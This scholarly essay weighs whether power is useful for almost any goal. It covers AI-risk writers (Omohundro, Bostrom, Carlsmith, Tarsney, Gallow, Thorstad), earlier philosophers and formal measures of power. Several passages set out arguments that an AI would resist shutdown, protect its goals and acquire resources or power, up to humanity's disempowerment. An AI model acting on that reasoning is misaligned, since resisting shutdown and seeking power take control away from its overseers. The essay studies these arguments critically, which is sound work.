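# Is power useful for almost any goal? The arguments for and against power as a convergent instrumental goal

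## What is claimed when power is called useful for almost any goal?

Decision theorists and philosophers of agency often use "power" to mean control over future options, meaning the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes, whether a person, a firm or a machine. Many philosophers have thought that power helps an agent almost whatever it wants. Someone who plans a hospital and someone who plans a casino have different goals, but both need land, money, permits and enough years of life to finish the building. Most of the modern literature on this idea is by writers on artificial intelligence, who wanted to predict the behaviour of machines whose goals nobody yet knows, but its basic concepts are older and apply to any agent.

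### The terms

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. A goal can be both. For example, most people want to stay alive for its own sake and also because it helps them carry out their plans. A *convergent instrumental goal* is an instrumental goal that an agent would have reason to pursue for most final goals it might have.

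Suppose Nora has a free Saturday, which she can spend at the coast, at the museum in the next town, or at home. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number representing how much she wants it. Hers assigns 1 to the coast, 0.6 to the museum and 0 to home. Storms may close the train line to the coast, so the probability that the train runs is 0.8. On Friday Nora must buy either a ticket to the coast or a day pass for every line, at the same price. On Saturday she learns whether the train to the coast is running and then decides where to go.

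Her situation can be drawn as a *decision tree*, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Any complete plan for moving through the tree gives her a *lottery*, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. With the ticket, the plan "coast if the train runs, home otherwise" yields the coast with probability 0.8 and home with probability 0.2. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so this plan's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. With the pass, she can go to the museum when the coast line is closed, which raises her expected utility to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

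The pass gives Nora more power than the ticket. By ignoring the museum, she can use the pass to get any lottery she could have with the ticket, and the pass also gives her lotteries that the ticket rules out.

Now suppose that a friend buys for Nora and has no idea what she likes. The friend's uncertainty is a *goal distribution*, an assignment of probabilities to the final goals Nora might have. The distribution is *symmetric* if it stays the same when the outcomes are relabelled, so that it favours none of them. Ignoring ties, there are six ways to rank three outcomes, and a symmetric distribution gives each a probability of one sixth. The pass does better than the ticket in the three rankings that put the museum above home. In the other three it does exactly as well, because home is always available and Nora would never choose the museum, so the friend should buy the pass. A *random agent*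 is an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is drawn from a stated goal distribution. If random agents in Nora's place toss a coin between equally good purchases, three quarters of them will buy the pass.

### How the modern claim arose

Stephen Omohundro gave the idea its first influential modern statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. He argued that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, so the robot will act to prevent being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. He argued similarly that systems will seek space, time, free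 energy and matter, since more of these help with almost any goal, and he repeated the point for physical and computational resources in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013).

This claim assumes that advanced agents maximise expected utility. Omohundro thought they would come to do so because an agent that does not can lose resources without gaining anything. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. He argued that competitors would exploit such a pattern, and that a machine able to rewrite itself would try to remove it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of such arguments but keeps expected utility as the standard model of instrumental rationality because it is compatible with any ranking of final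 outcomes.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try not to be turned off. He was surprised at how fiercely some audiences resisted it. The conditional is hard to dispute as a statement of one reason for self-protection. It is less clear that this reason must always outweigh the agent's other concerns when they conflict with it, and the phrase "should try" doesn't address such conflicts.

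Most later writers quote the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper starts from what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If so, knowing that an agent is intelligent reveals little about its final goals. Bostrom thought prediction was still possible because the same intermediate steps help achieve many different final goals. He disliked calling these steps "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies even though nobody has a drive to do it.

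His list of convergent instrumental values has five entries. The first is self-preservation, because an agent that survives can keep working for its goal, provided the goal extends some way into the future. The second is goal-content integrity, which means protecting one's final goals from change, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to act on it later. The others are cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Even an agent with a modest final goal may have a use for more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it has made 32 good ones, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility, though each check would add a little less than the one before.

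Power is not on Bostrom's list, but it became central in later work, especially Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". He defined it, roughly, as whatever tends to help many different agents, with many different aims, in the environment they share. This definition makes power useful but leaves open which things in the world count as power. He also described power in terms of the number of options an agent has. Other things equal, an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to something it prefers.

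Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis about what certain planning systems with faulty objectives will do, rather than a claim that definitions alone could establish. One piece of evidence he cites is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps. The hiders locked ramps that were of no direct use to them, because the seekers could use ramps to get in. The two teams had opposed goals that favoured the same means, but two goals in one small environment are limited evidence, and Carlsmith was unsure how much the players were planning.

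### Survival, information and resources as power

Most items on Bostrom's list count as power, and Tarsney explains why in terms of lotteries. A dead agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens when it does nothing. With a little idealisation, a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it normally has others too. Survival therefore gives an agent at least as many available lotteries as death does, and usually more.

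Information works similarly. Suppose Nora has the pass but must pick a platform before she knows whether the coast train is running, and a wrong guess sends her home. Heading for the coast has an expected value of 0.8, and heading for the museum 0.6. A free service bulletin would let her go to the coast if the train is running and to the museum if not. She couldn't follow that plan before, and it is worth 0.92. She loses nothing by reading the bulletin, since she can still do what she would have done without it.

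Money, energy and computing power count as power to the extent that they make an agent more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts. Tarsney thinks this is the weakest of the three connections, because no actual resource helps with every goal.

### Two claims in one sentence

Bostrom's definition packs a good deal into one sentence. It begins with things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. It ends with the words "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The beginning concerns what would help an agent if it had it. The end concerns what agents will go after. Applied to power, these become two separate claims:

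- The *value claim*: having power would help agents with most final goals.
- The *pursuit claim*: agents with most final goals would rationally seek power, given its costs and risks.

The word "implying" presents the second part of the claim as following from the first, and two recent critics have objected to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow calls the first part the Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis and reserves the name Instrumental Convergence Thesis for the second, which is about pursuit. He says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and calls the two parts Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He says that money would serve many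 of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

The examples look different, since one is about what the agent gives up and the other is about having several goals at once. In decision theory they are much the same. If a utility function covers everything the agent cares about, the harm to the bank's customers already lowers the utility of the robbery, just as the lost years lower the utility of pursuing the fortune.

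Nora's pass illustrates this gap. Suppose the station sells passes only on Saturday morning, and queuing for one would make her miss the only train to the coast. If someone handed her a pass, her best plan would still be worth 0.92. If she queues for one, her best option is the museum, worth 0.6, while the coast ticket gives her 0.8. So she would benefit from having a pass, but she shouldn't queue for one.

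Bostrom wrote that agents must weigh the benefits of better technology against what it takes to obtain it and learn to use it, and that agents without an easy way to gather resources may often find the effort not worthwhile. His "likely" and "many" also leave room for exceptions. So "implying" is stronger than what he argues in the pages that follow, and he is best read as treating the value claim as good evidence for the pursuit claim, not as proof of it.

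Loose wording easily hides the distinction. People often argue that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain something and conclude that it will probably try. Gallow points out that the phrase can mean either that success would be valuable or that the attempt would be rational. The meaning that is easier to establish is less informative about behaviour. Thorstad finds the same looseness in published definitions, where Adam Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo with Bales all word instrumental convergence as a claim about usefulness.

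Gallow's second thesis concerns what it would be rational for an agent to do, whereas Thorstad's Goal Pursuit concerns what agents are likely to do. To get from the first to the second, one must also assume that agents are rational enough to see the reason for seeking power and act on it. Bostrom supported this assumption by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. Carlsmith allowed for an exception, in which an AI system running an electrical grid might plan cleverly to send current to one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power. Thorstad also adds a third, much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. One can accept Goal Pursuit and reject this claim, since an agent can seek some power without seeking that much, as people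 do when they work for a salary but don't want to rule the world.

### What "most goals" means

All of these formulations depend on a quantity word. Bostrom's "a wide range" is weaker than "most", because a wide range of goals can still be a minority. Counting desires can't settle whether such a claim is true, since Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the one and infinitely many favour the other. An agent whose only aim is to destroy itself at once has no use for survival, but this one counterexample doesn't settle the question either, because nobody claimed that survival is useful for every goal.

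"Most" has a definite meaning only once we specify which goals count and how much weight each gets, and changing either can change the answer. Nora's friend, who knew nothing about her, gave the six rankings equal weight, and the pass then had an advantage in half of the cases and a disadvantage in none. Suppose instead that nine in ten people in Nora's town would rather stay at home than visit the museum. With that weighting, the pass brings a gain in only one case in ten. If the goals also include wishes about the purchase itself, for example because Nora's brother earns a commission on coast tickets, the pass may even do worse.

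Tarsney defines convergence for an agent whose goals are unknown. He considers goal distributions that are symmetric, that rule out no region of possible utility functions in advance, and that give probability zero to an agent indifferent between all outcomes. An instrumental goal is convergent, in the sense closest to ordinary usage, if a random agent is more likely to choose it than not under every such distribution. The entry *Instrumental convergence* on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, instead calls a kind of strategy convergent if it is best for "most compactly describable goals". Its example is the efficient transport of matter and energy, which would serve an agent that wants paperclips, diamonds, a button kept pressed or a flourishing civilisation. A person can state each of these goals in a few words. A symmetric distribution also gives weight to utility functions too irregular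 for anyone to write down, and what holds for most simple goals may not hold for most of these.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Omohundro and Bostrom defend the general idea of convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney lists Carlsmith, Dung, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Herman Cappelen and colleagues, and Alexander Turner and colleagues among those who have discussed power sympathetically as one of these goals. Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically. Gallow, Thorstad and the philosopher Nate Sharadin are doubtful, mostly about the pursuit claim. Gallow finds the value claim plausible for some of the goals on Bostrom's list. He also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but denies that this is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish a version of the claim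 strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Tarsney observes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly report a lack of support for the claim in their papers, and give no general argument that it is false. He thinks it contains "at least an element of truth", though this may be of limited use for prediction when nothing is known about the agent's final goals.

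## Did earlier philosophers find means that serve every end?

The idea that some means serve almost any end is centuries older than the phrase "convergent instrumental goal". Thomas Hobbes, Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and Alan Gewirth each defended a version of it for human beings. Only Hobbes used it mainly to explain behaviour, in his case why people who live without a government end up fighting. Kant used it to argue that neglecting one's talents is wrong, Rawls to compare people's shares in a just society, and Gewirth to try to derive human rights from the bare fact that people act.

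### Power as protection for what one has

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The good is "apparent" because it only has to seem good to the man. Some powers are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others, which Hobbes called instrumental, are things people acquire and then use to acquire more, such as riches, reputation and friends. He counted a reputation for power as power too, because it attracts people who need protection. He thought the greatest human power was that of a commonwealth, where most people have agreed to let one person direct their combined strength.

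Like Carlsmith's definition, this one makes power useful automatically and leaves open which things count as power. Hobbes often made that depend on circumstances, so very little on his list would help everyone everywhere. Riches are power if their owner is generous, because they win him friends and servants, but a miser's riches only expose him to envy. Noble birth is power only where nobles have privileges. An able general is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peace, and the reverse is true of an honest judge.

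In the next chapter, Hobbes argued that people seek ever more power. He denied that human desire ever comes to a final rest. Happiness, he thought, consists in moving from one desire to the next, so people want to enjoy things now and to make sure they can satisfy their later desires. Power is the means to both. He then added his most important premise, that a man cannot secure the power he already has without acquiring more. He concluded that all mankind has a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Even someone who would be content with moderate power has to gain more to keep it, so greed need not be the cause.

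Suppose a farmer has a full barn and wants no more grain. If his neighbours are hungry and armed, he needs a fence, then a guard, then money for the guard's wages, and then a way to stop the guard from robbing him. He can take all these steps without ever wanting more grain. But he can stop if a magistrate protects every barn in the valley for a small tax.

The premise that power is never safe without more power is the weakest step, because its truth depends on what other people are doing. Hobbes himself described people who stop seeking more power. He wrote that those who love ease, fear wounds and death, or want leisure for study are inclined to obey a common power that protects them. Poor and hardy men who resent their condition are inclined to keep a war going, and so are men who want military command, because they can win that honour only in war. Fear of oppression can lead a man either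 to strike first or to seek help from others. So even for Hobbes, what people ultimately want affects whether they keep gathering power.

A defender could reply that the obedient subject has also gained power in a sense, because he is now more likely to keep his life and property. That seems right, and it supports the value claim. But he gained this security by letting someone else rule him, which is hard to describe as an endless pursuit of power. Hobbes's argument for such a pursuit applies to people who have no protector they can trust, and it is stronger when they have rivals.

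### Skills for ends one does not have yet

Hobbes's farmer knows what he is afraid of losing, whereas Kant described people who prepare for ends they cannot yet name. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, Kant compared a physician who wants to cure a man with a poisoner who wants to kill one. Each needs instructions that work, and the two sets are equally good purely as instructions. He also observed that parents have their children taught many things because nobody can tell in early youth which ends a person will later have. The parents are in much the same position as the friend who buys Nora's rail pass without knowing where she would like to go.

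Later in the book (4:423), Kant used a similar thought to argue for a duty to develop one's talents. He imagined a man who has a talent that he could make useful with practice, but who is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself. Kant's test is whether the man could will that everyone live by the same policy, as if it were a law of nature. Kant granted that a world of idle people could exist, but he thought the man could not will it, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of his capacities, which serve him for all sorts of possible purposes.

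Kant needs three premises. Rational people will the indispensable means to their ends, as far as those means are within their reach. They will have ends that they cannot now foresee. Developed capacities are means to ends of almost every kind. All three are plausible, but they do not show that a rational person "necessarily wills" the development of his talents, and this inference is the weakest step in the argument. The first premise covers what people must have for ends they actually hold, whereas a talent, if trained, might help with an end they might come to hold. The idle man can answer that his only end is pleasure and that he has enough money for it. He may be imprudent, since the money could run out, but then the argument depends on probabilities, and the years of practice count against training the talent.

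Nobody can develop every capacity. Someone who spends years practising the violin can't spend them learning surgery, so people have to guess which ends they are likely to have. Kant partly allowed for this by counting self-development among the wider duties, which leave people latitude in how to fulfil them. But he could not base the duty on skills being usually useful, because he held that a duty must apply to every rational being and cannot rest on particular human inclinations. He also wrote that our capacities are given to us to serve our possible ends, which suggests a belief about what nature intends. Readers who don't share that belief have less reason to agree with him.

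The example of the parents still holds despite these objections. Following it makes sense for anyone who does not know what a person will want and who will care about it when the time comes. Both conditions matter, since someone might foresee a change in their own goals but not want to help the person they would become.

### Goods that a rational person wants whatever else they want

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know neither their place in that society nor what they value in life. Such people still need a way to tell whether one arrangement is better for them than another, so Rawls introduced primary goods, "things which it is supposed a rational man wants whatever else he wants". The social primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities, income,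 wealth and a sense of one's own worth. In the first edition, Rawls also listed powers.

Rawls assumed that every rational person has a plan of life, which arranges their aims so that they do not conflict. Whatever the plan, a person with more of the primary goods can generally expect more success in carrying it out. People who do not know their plans should therefore prefer more of these goods to less. Rawls gave little argument for the list. He wrote that it seems evident that "in general" these things fit the description, and elsewhere that people "normally" need them.

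These qualifications do little to weaken Rawls's project, because he needed a public measure that reasonable people could accept. People can agree about who has more money and more rights much more easily than about who has the better life. Rawls also assumed that rational people can adjust what they want to their situation. This makes the idea of all-purpose goods easier to defend, since people may change their plans if the goods don't suit them. An agent with a fixed final goal would not adjust its goal in this way, so Rawls's claim does not apply to such agents without further argument.

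Two critics soon denied that primary goods serve all plans equally well. According to Adrian Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that if the people behind the veil prefer more wealth to less, they will help to create a society based on that preference. One of them who then discovered that she was a socialist would find this society unacceptable. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualists over people whose conception of the good depends on how members of a society are related to each other. Money and liberty help someone who wants to sail round the world alone much more than they help someone who believes that a good life is possible only in a community whose members share one faith and work for common ends.

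Piper points out that these critics assume the people behind the veil are the same people who later live in the chosen society and can come to regret the choice. The critics need this assumption to complain that the socialist has to live with a decision she made in ignorance. They do not need it for the simpler point that wealth serves some goals better than others, which is what matters for the usefulness of power.

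Rawls had already given one reply in the book. Some people may not want more of the primary goods, for religious or other reasons, but nobody compels them to take a larger share. This is a good answer to a monk who wants to own nothing, provided he loses nothing by turning down an offer. But it does not answer Schwartz's socialist well, because she objects to what life is like in a society where everyone wants more, and giving away her own money would not change that.

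In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls answered both critics. He understood wealth broadly enough to include what people control together, for instance as members of a church, so wanting more of it need not mean wanting more private property. He also denied that a theory of justice must favour every conception of the good equally. He wanted fairness between persons. If a way of life could not keep its followers in a society with equal freedom and mutual toleration, he questioned whether anyone should regret its passing. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Kymlicka later defended liberals in general against the charge of individualist bias, and argued that three versions of the charge rest on misreadings of liberal theory.

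From the early 1980s Rawls also revised the book's account of primary goods, partly in response to critics. He now described them as what people need as free and equal citizens. These moves may well rescue his theory of justice, but they also give up much of the original claim about means and ends. A society can treat two people fairly while its money and liberties help one of them enormously and the other hardly at all. A list of what citizens need is also narrower than a list of what any rational person would want.

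### Conditions of acting at all

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth looked for means that everyone needs, whatever their purposes. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. He held that acting successfully requires freedom, which is control over one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, and well-being, which covers life, health and the other abilities and conditions needed for successful action. Every agent must therefore regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Gewirth then argued that every agent must claim rights to both and grant the same rights to all other agents, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains. Only the first stage of the argument, about what agents need in order to act, bears on the usefulness of power.

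That stage makes a stronger claim than anything in Rawls, because it isn't qualified by "generally" or "normally". Gewirth held that an agent who rejects the conclusion contradicts himself.

Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, tested this on an imaginary agent called Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. Zeke needs the law not to interfere with these rituals. Gewirth thought an agent must value a much broader freedom, one that supports many purposes besides its own. For Zeke, this would include the freedom to worship Marduk, a rival god. Regan found no good reason why Zeke must want that freedom. Many legal systems have permitted one religion while forbidding others, so Zeke could be free to worship Baal without being free to worship Marduk. He considers Marduk-worship an abomination and might be glad to see it banned.

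Gewirth answered that Zeke contradicts himself by claiming religious freedom only for worshippers of Baal, because he would claim the freedom to worship Marduk if he were a Marduk-worshipper. Regan replied that Zeke can, without contradiction, agree that he would think Marduk-worship good if he practised it, and add that he would then be mistaken. On Gewirth's assumptions, every agent would think their purposes good, whatever those purposes were. But Zeke does not believe the much stranger claim that any purposes he might have had are good.

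The broader freedom also includes a capacity to choose, and here Gewirth has a better case, because choosing one god might take the same capacity as choosing another. Regan doubted this, since Baal might care only about whether certain bodies perform certain movements at certain times. If so, Zeke would be content for the priests to control his body through electrodes in his brain. Regan allowed that agents may in general have reason to value unused capacities as insurance, as Zeke might value the ability to choose the rituals himself in case the electrodes fail. But if being free to choose is incompatible with being under the priests' control, Zeke would be swapping a reliable guarantee for a less reliable one, since free people sometimes suffer from weakness of will. He might even welcome a compulsion to worship Baal, because it would protect him from changing his mind.

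Zeke wants to guard against a change of mind, which is a case of what Bostrom called goal-content integrity. This aim can conflict with keeping options open. The parents in Kant's example want their child to be able to pursue whatever the child comes to value, while Zeke wants to prevent his later self from pursuing anything but Baal. Both know that goals can change, and whether they want more options or fewer depends on how they regard the goals that might come later.

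An agent need not value even its own life. Regan borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams a distinction between projects that people want to stay alive to finish, such as proving a famous theorem, and projects that they want to pursue only while they happen to be alive, such as eating at every three-star restaurant in France. Zeke's worship may be of the second kind. Regan also considered Joan, who wants to be dead. She has to be alive to do anything towards this goal, but she would already have what she wants if she were dead. He concluded that a person can value an end without valuing something they need to act for it. Whether a means is worth having depends on how likely the end is with it compared with how likely it is without it.

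When Regan first read his paper at a conference, many in the audience objected that he relied too much on zealots, but he also gives a more ordinary example. A pianist who reflects on why playing is valuable may notice that the same reasons apply to the violin, to poetry and even to botany, and she should then value the freedom to do all of them. But if she thinks video games are a stultifying waste of time, she need not value the freedom to play them. How much freedom she should want depends on what she thinks is good, so Gewirth cannot infer it from the mere fact that she acts.

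The argument also gives little support to wanting ever more power. Anyone who is already acting has enough freedom and well-being to act, which gives them a reason to keep both but not, by itself, a reason to accumulate more. Gewirth did include what he called additive goods, such as education, which raise a person's ability to achieve their purposes. But people can act for a purpose without raising their abilities, so the case for additive goods has to be that they are useful for a wide range of plans. Schwartz and Nagel disputed that claim when Rawls made it about wealth.

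### Necessity, general usefulness and security

Each of the four philosophers tried to get from the fact that people have ends to a conclusion about means, while saying as little as possible about those ends. None assumed that people want power for its own sake. They differ in how much the chooser knows. Behind Rawls's veil people know nothing about their own values, and Regan thought that the concerns of such an abstract agent were irrelevant to real agents. He preferred Gewirth's starting point, an agent with a definite purpose. But a definite purpose gives an agent reason to want only the means to that purpose. Kant's parents and Rawls's choosers want a wide range of means because they don't know what ends those means will later serve.

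The arguments also differ in how many people they cover and how much power they give those people reason to want. Nearly everyone who acts needs some ability and some freedom, but they don't need much, and most already have enough. Skills and money can be worth having in larger amounts, though how much they help depends on the plan, and a few plans go better without them. Only Hobbes's appeal to security has no natural stopping point, because a person can always lose what they have to someone stronger. His argument also depends most on circumstances, since it loses most of its force once people have a protector they can trust.

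## Can power be defined without saying what the agent wants?

Definitions like those of Hobbes and Carlsmith make power useful automatically, and Gallow argues that this also makes the value claim uninteresting. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside, then more of it can never be bad for you, because you can leave the ability unused. But the same is true of birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena, if having them has no downside, and this gives us no reason to think that superintelligent machines will carry candles or dance.

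This definition also makes power different for each agent. If we don't know what an agent wants, we don't know what would count as power for it, so we can't predict what it will try to get. Gallow adds that we would have no reason to think its power and humanity's can each grow only if the other shrinks.

The alternative is to define power without mentioning goals, for example as having more options. Whether power is useful is then an open question. Gallow points out that more options take longer to think through, so a rational person may prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up. Having more options than other people can also make those people resentful or competitive.

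Tarsney defends a definition of power that doesn't mention goals. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes available all the same lotteries and some others. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. The proof is fairly elementary, and he grants that the result might seem too trivial to be interesting, but replies that it also has implications for what agents will risk. Nora's rail pass was worth 0.92 to her and her coast ticket 0.8. Suppose she can swap the ticket for a gamble that leaves her at home with probability *p* and otherwise gives her the pass. The gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.92, which is more than 0.8 as long as *p* is below about 0.13, so she would accept a one in ten chance of losing her day out. Someone who likes the museum less than staying at home would accept no risk, because the pass is worth no more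 to them than the ticket.

Tarsney also replies that the same simple result covers survival and information, which others had defended separately as convergent goals. The result is idealised, since real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, but theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games are idealised too, and people still learn from them.

This answers the charge that the claim is empty, but it doesn't fully answer Gallow's objection. A box of free candles also makes new lotteries available, so on Tarsney's definition it gives its owner more power, and a random agent is more likely to accept it than refuse it. Money seems different because it helps with many more goals and helps more with them. Having extra lotteries doesn't capture that difference. Tarsney's more demanding relation comes closer, though real resources fit it only roughly.

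### Power to do things and power over people

In politics, "power" often means power over other people. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes held that one person exercises power over another by affecting them in a way contrary to their interests. He thought people could do this by winning open disputes, keeping an issue off the agenda, or shaping what others want. An account like this can't leave out wants and interests, because applying it requires a view about what is good for the person affected.

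Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), instead took power to be the ability to bring things about, which includes getting other people to do something. In the 2005 edition of his own book, Lukes accepted that power is a capacity and that acting against people's interests is only one way of using it.

Tarsney's definition concerns the power to bring things about, and he gives an example in which one person's power does not reduce anyone else's. Some friends ordering a pizza all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power. Morriss distinguished what people could do under suitable conditions from what they can do as things stand. The friends have absolute power only as things stand, because it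 depends on how the others are disposed to behave. If one of them became stubborn about anchovies, the others would lose it.

When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one of them can get her way only if the others can't stop her. Tarsney thinks power must then be at least partly rivalrous, but he leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself has reason to take it from others. So even a proof that everyone benefits from being able to do more would not show that everyone benefits from dominating others.

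### Counting options

The simplest measure of power that leaves goals out is the number of options an agent has. Economists have studied it as a measure of freedom of choice, and *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) explains how it differs from other ways of comparing menus. Suppose Nora prefers the coast to the museum, and compare a menu with only the coast, one with only the museum, and one with both. If she cares only about where she goes, the menu with both is exactly as good as the one with only the coast, since she will choose the coast either way. If she also values having a choice, or thinks she may change her mind, she should prefer the menu with both. In each case, the menu with only the museum comes last. But a ranking based only on freedom of choice, ignoring how good the options are, puts the two one-item menus level and the menu with both above them,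 whatever Nora prefers.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked what such rankings must look like in general. They proposed three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

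Each sounds reasonable, but together they imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. The coast alone and the zoo alone offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice. By independence, they remain equal when the museum is added to both. The museum alone and the cinema alone are also equal, and remain so when the zoo is added to both. So the menu of coast and museum equals that of zoo and museum, which equals that of zoo and cinema. Replacing options one at a time like this shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. By strict monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding a further option to both menus shows that three offer more than two, and so on. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the resulting principle "naive".

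A well-known objection concerns options that are nearly the same. A traveller who can only take the train and one who can only drive a blue car are equally free, because neither has a choice. If each is also offered a red car, the independence axiom implies that they are still equally free. But the traveller who can choose between a train and a car seems to have more real choice than the one who can choose between two colours of car. The axiom is at fault, because how much an option adds depends on which options are already available. The economist Amartya Sen also objected to judging freedom without regard to the quality of the options, since three dreadful options don't seem to make someone as free as three good ones.

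We could instead count kinds of option, so that the red and blue cars count once, but then we have to decide which options are of the same kind. Colour matters to a driver who must arrive at a wedding in a car that matches the bridesmaids' dresses. Any two options differ in some way, and some possible goal could depend on that difference. To treat two options as one, we have to assume that the difference between them doesn't matter for any goal we care about.

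Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows how the measurement depends on what we assume about preferences. With no preferences, we count options. With a single preference ranking, we compare the best option on each menu. With several rankings, we can say that one menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, under every ranking, its best option is at least as good as the other's. Adding a red car to a menu that has only a blue one then increases freedom only if at least one ranking places red above blue. This avoids counting duplicates as extra freedom, but someone has to choose the rankings.

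People who count options must also decide whether to count outcomes, acts or whole plans. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives roulette, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with roulette. A preference for acts that allow more choices later would therefore favour roulette, even though only the safe option guarantees survival.

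### When one position includes another

Under Tarsney's definition, we compare two positions only when one offers everything the other does, so we don't have to count options or decide whether two cars are worth more than a car and a train.

It is also closely related to Foster's effective freedom. Suppose each option on a menu leads to one certain outcome. If one menu contains everything on another, its best option is at least as good whatever the agent wants. If it lacks something the other has, an agent who wants that thing most would do better with the other. So one menu includes another exactly when its best option is at least as good under every possible ranking of the outcomes. Because the comparison must hold for every goal, it needs no information about which goal the agent has, but it also leaves most pairs of positions unranked. A law degree and a medical degree each open careers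 that the other doesn't, so neither includes the other.

Gallow's worry about long menus still applies. A defender of inclusion can reply that going to the coast after agonising for an hour over twenty alternatives is a different outcome from going there at once, so the longer menu does not include the shorter one. That seems right, but the more finely we describe outcomes, the fewer cases of inclusion we find.

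### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a measure that gives every position a number. They wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot without a goal designed for the particular task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that, on average, a player with more available moves does better, other things being equal.

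Klyubin and colleagues count two actions as one if they have the same effect on the agent's senses. Counting the possible actions themselves would be too crude, since different actions may have the same result, and one action may have several. For example, they ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. Both reveal the same page, but the movements feel different, so the answer depends on what the agent can perceive.

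They then treat the agent's actions as a message and its later observations as the message received. Let *A* be a sequence of actions and *S* what the agent observes afterwards. The entropy H(*S*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the observation is. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did. The difference is the information that the observation carries about the actions:

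I(*A*;*S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S*|*A*)

Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can take across all probability distributions over the agent's action sequences. It measures how much the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

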